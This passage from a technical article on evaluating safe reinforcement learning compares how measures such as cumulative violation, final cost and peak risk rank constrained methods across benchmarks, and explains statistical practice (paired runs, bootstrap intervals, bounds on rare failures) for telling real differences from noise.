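| Total cost or cost rate over 10 episodes | C | A | B |
| Total cost over 60 episodes | A | C | B |
| Excess cost | B | C | A |
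| Violation frequency | C | A | B |
| Mean violation size | B | A | C |
| Worst-episode cost | B | C | A |
| Tail mean (worst two episodes) | B | C | A |
| Longest recovery time | C | A | B |
| Last episode over budget | A | C | B |

The table contains five of the six possible rankings of the three methods. Each method comes first on at least three measures, so someone could promote any of them by choosing which measures to report.

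But the costs in the table are invented, so we can't use it to estimate how often measures disagree in practice. In real comparisons, large differences between methods usually show up on every measure. Small differences often change direction from one measure to another, but most of those reversals could be noise.

### Final results and training violations in CRAX

The largest comparison is by Tomilin and colleagues, who tested PPO and seven safe learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs for each combination and the usual cost budget of 25. A method wins a task at a given level if it earns the highest reward among the methods whose final cost is below the budget. P3O, which raises its penalty on cost while the agent is violating the constraint, wins 8 of the 24. FOCOPS, which limits how far each update can move the policy, wins 6, and no other method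 wins more than 3.

The researchers also measured cumulative violation, the average excess cost during training as a fraction of the budget, but only for four of the methods and only at the easiest level. P3O had or tied for the highest value on seven of the eight tasks. The exception was Point Circle, where a robot has to circle inside a boundary. Two of the seven were ties at zero because no method went over the budget, so P3O was strictly the worst on at most five.

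P3O's best final results and its worst violations during training mostly come from different experiments, so they are weak evidence that the choice of metric reverses its ranking. Six of its eight wins are at the harder levels, where the paper doesn't report cumulative violation. Another is on a task where no method went over the budget. The only task on which P3O both won and could have had the most violation is Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping some feet off the ground.

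A win also depends mainly on reward. At the hardest level of Spider Lift, P3O won with a reward of 0.1, compared with 15.6 for PPO, because all five methods that met the budget had learned almost nothing.

It is fairer to compare cumulative violation with final cost. These are the final costs at the easiest level, without the two tasks that had no violations:

| Task | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
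|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Point Goal | 24.9 | 24.9 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| Reacher Reach | 23.9 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 24.6 |
| Humanoid Velocity | 12.0 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 3.1 |
| Spider Lift | 9.6 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 1.6 |
| Point Push | 17.6 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Point Circle | 25.3 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 32.5 |

P3O has the highest or joint highest final cost on four of the six tasks. On Point Circle, P3O is not the worst by either measure. The worst method differs between the two measures only on Spider Lift, where PPOPID's final cost is 0.3 higher than P3O's. An evaluator who looked only at final cost would therefore still have suspected that P3O was the least safe of the four methods.

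Final cost doesn't show how large the violations were. On Humanoid Velocity, the speed-limit task on which three of these four methods went over the budget before ending within it, P3O's final cost was only 19.3, but its excess cost, averaged over all of training, was larger than the entire budget. FOCOPS never went over, probably because it had barely learned to run. It earned a reward of 228, compared with about 2,400 for each of the two Lagrangian methods.

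Comparing PPOLag with PPOPID is a better way to look for a reversal. PPOLag uses the standard Lagrangian update, and PPOPID uses Stooke and colleagues' improved one. PPOPID had less cumulative violation on every task where either method violated the constraint. PPOLag had the lower final cost on Humanoid Velocity and Point Push, but only by 2.3 on each. With ten runs, a typical 95% confidence interval on Point Push extends about 30% either side of the average, or roughly 5 units for these two methods. Their final costs on that task are therefore effectively tied, and PPOPID ranks ahead on cumulative violation.

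Small differences can also change the count of wins. At the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2 but had a final cost of 25.1, so PPOLag won with a reward of 34.3 and a final cost of 24.9. Accepting any final cost below 27 would have changed the winner on 4 of the 24 combinations of task and level, and reduced P3O's lead over FOCOPS to 7 wins against 6.

Measuring reward throughout training also changes how the methods compare. Tomilin and colleagues calculated reward efficiency, which is the average reward during training divided by the best final reward of any safe method they compared on that task. P3O had the highest average, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID, but it also did more harm during training.

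All these agents learned from scratch. The paper's transfer experiments are closer to adaptation. In some, an agent trains with PPO, which ignores cost, for half of its steps and then switches to a safe method. The dynamics stay the same, but the agent now has to obey a constraint. In others, agents move through the three difficulty levels in turn, and on Point Push the goal begins to move at the second level.

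For both kinds of experiment, the researchers report only final reward and cost. On the hardest version of Reacher Reach, every safe method except FOCOPS was still over the budget at the end of transfer. PPO's final cost on this task after full training was 105.6, so the safe methods probably started far over the budget. The final results leave out that early period. The researchers log cost every million steps, so they could calculate cumulative violation without repeating the runs.

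### An early reversal in Safety Gym

The 2019 Safety Gym paper reported both final and cumulative measures. The results below are averages over 18 environments, with three runs in each, scaled so that PPO scores 1. PPO and TRPO are both standard algorithms that ignore cost. Final violation is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the budget.

| Method | Return | Final violation | Cost rate |
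|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

On both safety measures, the Lagrangian methods do far better than CPO, and CPO does better than the two standard algorithms. Only the order of the two Lagrangian methods changes between measures. TRPO-Lagrangian has the lower final violation, and PPO-Lagrangian has the lower cost rate.

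Ray and colleagues also give averages for each of the three robots, which reveal where this disagreement comes from:

| Robot | Final violation, PPO-Lagrangian | Final violation, TRPO-Lagrangian | Cost rate, PPO-Lagrangian | Cost rate, TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Point | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.278 | 0.274 |
| Car | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.238 | 0.244 |
| Doggo | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.218 | 0.277 |

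TRPO-Lagrangian is better on both measures with Point, and PPO-Lagrangian is better on both with Car. Nearly all of the overall gap in cost rate comes from Doggo, the robot for which PPO-Lagrangian had a return of zero. Without Doggo, the two cost rates are 0.258 and 0.259. TRPO-Lagrangian's lead in final violation comes mainly from Point. The overall ranking therefore reverses between the two measures because each algorithm's lead comes mainly from a different robot.

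The reversal also disappears in the set of six environments that the researchers recommend to people with limited computing power. TRPO-Lagrangian has the lower final violation there, 0.025 against 0.056, and the cost rates are nearly equal, at 0.322 and 0.323. Each environment has three runs and the tables give no confidence intervals, so it is hard to tell whether either overall difference would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

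More recent results suggest that measures of violations during training often agree. Zhang and colleagues put three versions of the Lagrangian update into four algorithms and tested them on two tasks, giving eight comparisons. In seven of them, violation frequency, violation size and average cost rank the three versions identically. In the eighth, the two older versions swap places because their violation frequencies differ by 0.6 percentage points. The agreement is not very surprising, because an agent that violates its constraint less often and by less will usually have a lower average cost too.

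The metrics' rankings differ more when comparing different algorithms. On a task where a car pushes a box, the PPO version of the researchers' method was over the budget less often than the DDPG version (42% against 47%), but its violations were about four times as large (11.7 against 2.9). The PPO version's frequency has a reported spread of 15 percentage points, so its 5-point advantage may well be chance.

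### Violations under repeated traffic changes

Neither benchmark includes a dynamics shift in these results. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* tests agents under many such shifts. A simulated car must merge onto a highway while the traffic switches between patterns that differ in density, speed, aggressiveness and sensor noise. The method forecasts how much the traffic will change and compares this with the size of changes the agent has recovered from before. If the forecast change is too large, the method penalises risky actions during learning, uses a shield to replace them, or both.

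The study compares these three variants with an agent that has no protection. Early violations are the share of unsafe steps in the 1,000 steps after a switch. Late violations, which the paper calls tail violations, are the share between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. Peak risk is the highest share in any stretch of 1,000 steps. The table gives averages over ten seeds with 95% confidence intervals:

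| Variant | Early violations | Peak risk | Late violations |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No protection | 0.0690 ± 0.0069 | 0.0840 ± 0.0039 | 0.0698 ± 0.0054 |
| Penalty only | 0.0560 ± 0.0218 | 0.0415 ± 0.0267 | 0.0598 ± 0.0054 |
| Shield only | 0.0510 ± 0.0118 | 0.0335 ± 0.0167 | 0.0308 ± 0.0064 |
| Penalty and shield | 0.0440 ± 0.0103 | 0.0535 ± 0.0098 | 0.0402 ± 0.0031 |

The unprotected agent is worst on all three measures. The combined variant comes first on early violations, second on late violations and third on peak risk. The shield alone comes first on late violations and peak risk.

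The combined variant's lead on early violations is too small to rely on. If we treat the variants as independent, the uncertainty in a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared intervals. The shield alone had 0.007 ± 0.016 more early violations than the combined variant, so it could easily be the better of the two on this metric. It had 0.009 ± 0.007 fewer late violations, which is firmer evidence of a difference. The data therefore support preferring the shield alone on late violations, but they don't establish that the combined variant is better soon after a switch.

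More basically, the peak-risk column is inconsistent with the early-violations column. Peak risk is the highest rate over any 1,000 steps, so it cannot be lower than early violations, which average several such rates from the same run. Yet the shield's peak risk is 0.0335 and its early violations are 0.0510, and the penalty-only variant's peak risk is also lower than its early violations. At least one of the columns must come from different data or a different calculation from the one in the paper, so the peak-risk ranking is unreliable.

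The measures also provide little information about recovery from any one change. The traffic has a 50% chance of switching at every step, so the 1,000 steps after a switch contain about 500 further switches. This may be why the unprotected agent's early and late violations are almost identical. The study also tested less frequent switching, but even the least frequent setting had a switch about every 100 steps. Measuring recovery would require the traffic to stay the same for at least as long as the window, which is 5,000 steps for late violations.

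The study doesn't report how well the agents drove, so some variants might have had fewer violations because the car held back. Another paper on the same driving task does include reward. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, compares an unconstrained agent, one with fixed safety rules, and one whose rules change with the traffic:

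| Agent | Violations | Reward | Clearance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unconstrained | 165.10 ± 15.05 | 177.56 ± 8.87 | 1,857 ± 155 |
| Fixed rules | 4.76 ± 0.09 | 119.48 ± 2.74 | 2,024 ± 43 |
| Adaptive rules | 1.55 ± 0.01 | 109.70 ± 1.21 | 1,913 ± 30 |

The ranking by reward is the exact opposite of the ranking by violations, which is probably the clearest reversal in any of these studies. Clearance, which Tomashevskiy treats as a safety buffer, gives a third ranking, with the fixed rules first. The gaps between the two constrained agents are large compared with the standard deviations (the numbers after ±). Violations are a better guide to harm than clearance, since a car can keep plenty of room on average and still sometimes get too close.

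### Telling a reversal from noise

Two equally safe methods will rarely get the same score, so one will come first on each measure by luck. If two measures are unrelated, they will rank the two methods in opposite orders half the time. The traffic study compares four methods on three measures, which gives 18 opportunities for a reversal (six pairs of methods times three pairs of measures). One or two reversals among the averages are therefore weak evidence that the choice of measure changes the ranking.

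Reinforcement learning is especially prone to this problem because results vary so much between runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 analysis by Agarwal and colleagues of a video-game benchmark. When researchers compared only the averages of five runs per game, a change with no real effect looked like an improvement more than half the time.

An evaluator can claim a reversal only if one method is better on the first measure and worse on the second, and the confidence intervals for both differences exclude zero.

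The intervals should reflect the number of independent adaptation runs, because episodes within a run share the same agent. A's costs fall from 90 to 8 as it learns, so its ten episodes are not ten independent measurements. Similarly, testing one trained agent a thousand times gives a precise result for that agent but no information about how the next one would turn out. *Why2Speak* (2026) likewise treats whole training runs as the unit of analysis when it compares training objectives.

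Tomashevskiy's table of driving results is based on 30 runs from ten seeds. If the three runs from each seed share a trained agent, there are only ten independent results, and an interval calculated from 30 would be too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. The table also gives a standard deviation of 0.01 for a count that averages 1.55, but a whole-number count with that average must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.5. Each run's figure is therefore probably an average over many episodes, and the spread between runs doesn't measure how much individual episodes varied.

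**Give every method the same shifts.** Some floors are more slippery than others, and a method that happens to get the easy ones will look safer. Suppose an evaluator trains six new agents with method A and six with method C, and has one of each adapt to each of six floors:

| Floor | Total cost, A | Total cost, C | Difference | Final cost, A | Final cost, C | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
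| 1 | 255 | 178 | 77 | 8 | 12 | −4 |
| 2 | 310 | 240 | 70 | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| 3 | 190 | 130 | 60 | 7 | 12 | −5 |
| 4 | 420 | 325 | 95 | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 | 230 | 170 | 60 | 9 | 14 | −5 |
| 6 | 335 | 245 | 90 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| **Average** | **290** | **215** | **75** | **10** | **12** | **−2** |

If the evaluator doesn't pair the results by floor, the 95% interval for the difference in total cost is 75 ± 98, which includes zero, so it is unclear which method is better. If they calculate the difference on each floor first, the interval is 75 ± 16, and A is clearly worse. The slippery floors raise both methods' costs, so subtracting one cost from the other on each floor removes most of that variation.

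A has a lower average final cost than C, but the interval for the difference is −2 ± 3.3, which includes zero. The evaluator can report that C had a lower total cost and that the final costs were too close to separate, but not that the two measures rank the methods in opposite orders. PPOLag and PPOPID on Point Push probably fit the same pattern.

The benefit of pairing depends on how strongly the two methods' results rise and fall together. For n pairs,

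> variance of the average difference = (σ_A² + σ_C² − 2ρσ_Aσ_C) / n

where σ_A and σ_C are the standard deviations of the two methods' results and ρ is the correlation between them. In the table, ρ for total cost is above 0.99, which is much tidier than real data would be. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves that pairing reduces the variance only if the correlation is positive. Giving two agents the same random seed may not be enough, because they soon take different actions and the same random numbers then affect different events. Giving them the same floor is more likely to help. The traffic study used the same sequence of switches for every variant with a given seed, so its intervals for differences might be narrower if it reported paired results.

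**Resample whole runs.** The intervals in the floor example assume that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. This is doubtful for violations, since one disastrous run can be far worse than the rest. An alternative is the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing results:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    draw n floors from the n floors, with replacement
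    keep the results of A and C on each floor together
    for each measure:
        save the average difference between A and C
for each measure:
    report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the saved differences
```

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses a version of this procedure with 50,000 repeats and 50 seeds shared by all variants. If each trained agent adapts to several floors, the procedure should draw agents first, then floors within each agent. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) does the equivalent for language-model agents with three training seeds, and describes the resulting intervals as only approximate.

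Bootstrap intervals are unreliable with only three runs. The chance of drawing the lowest run three times is 1 in 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% left outside each end of a 95% interval. The interval therefore stretches from the lowest run to the highest. It misses the true median whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it, which happens 25% of the time if the runs are independent.

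Someone who checks all 18 comparisons for a reversal should use wider confidence intervals than someone who chose one comparison in advance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. For 18 comparisons, this means using 99.7% intervals instead of 95% ones, which makes each interval about 1.8 times as wide with ten paired runs. Without a paired analysis, the shield's advantage over the combined variant on late violations would probably not remain significant after this correction.

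The interquartile mean, a popular remedy for noisy averages, is unsuitable for violations because it excludes the worst runs. Agarwal and colleagues proposed this metric, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This makes sense for game scores, where an unusually lucky run could distort the comparison. But if eight of ten robots each have a total cost of 200 and the other two each have a total cost of 2,000, the ordinary mean is 560, while the interquartile mean is only 200 because it leaves out the two robots that did most of the damage.

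### How many runs are enough

To find out how many seeds their benchmark needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times on all eight tasks at the easiest level. The 95% interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five, and it narrowed slowly after that. With ten seeds, it was about ±5% on the easiest tasks and ±30% on the hardest.

A narrow interval from a few runs can be misleading. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to give similar results. These intervals are all for final reward and final cost, averaged over the methods. Intervals for total cost during adaptation could be wider, since a single bad run can account for much of the total.

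More runs are necessary when the evaluator cares about rare failures, such as a robot breaking during adaptation. If the true failure rate is 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A perfect record over 30 runs therefore only just rules out a rate of 10%. The general formula for the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n runs without a failure is

> highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

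The table compares this with the width of an ordinary confidence interval for an average, in units of the standard deviation between runs:

| Runs | 95% interval extends either side by | Highest plausible failure rate after no failures |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 9.0 standard deviations | 78% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.7 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.5 | 14% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 10% |

Five or ten runs may be enough to compare average costs if the methods differ a lot, but they provide very little information about rare failures. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses a slightly more cautious formula and gives an interval of 0 to 7.1% for an event that never happens in its 50 runs.

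*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) compares methods that update a robot's policy after deployment, and plots the share of 20 seeds whose current policy exceeds the cost limit at each stage. This plot is useful because it shows how many runs were unsafe. But even when none of the 20 exceeds the limit, the true share could be as high as 14%.

Small differences in failure counts are also weak grounds for a ranking. Suppose none of ten runs fails with one method and two of ten fail with another. If the methods were equally safe and two of the twenty runs failed, there would be a 24% chance that both failures came from the second method.

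Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. This may be feasible in a fast simulator, but few laboratories could repeat an adaptation that often on a physical robot. After three successful runs on hardware, an evaluator can only rule out failure rates above 63% with the same confidence.
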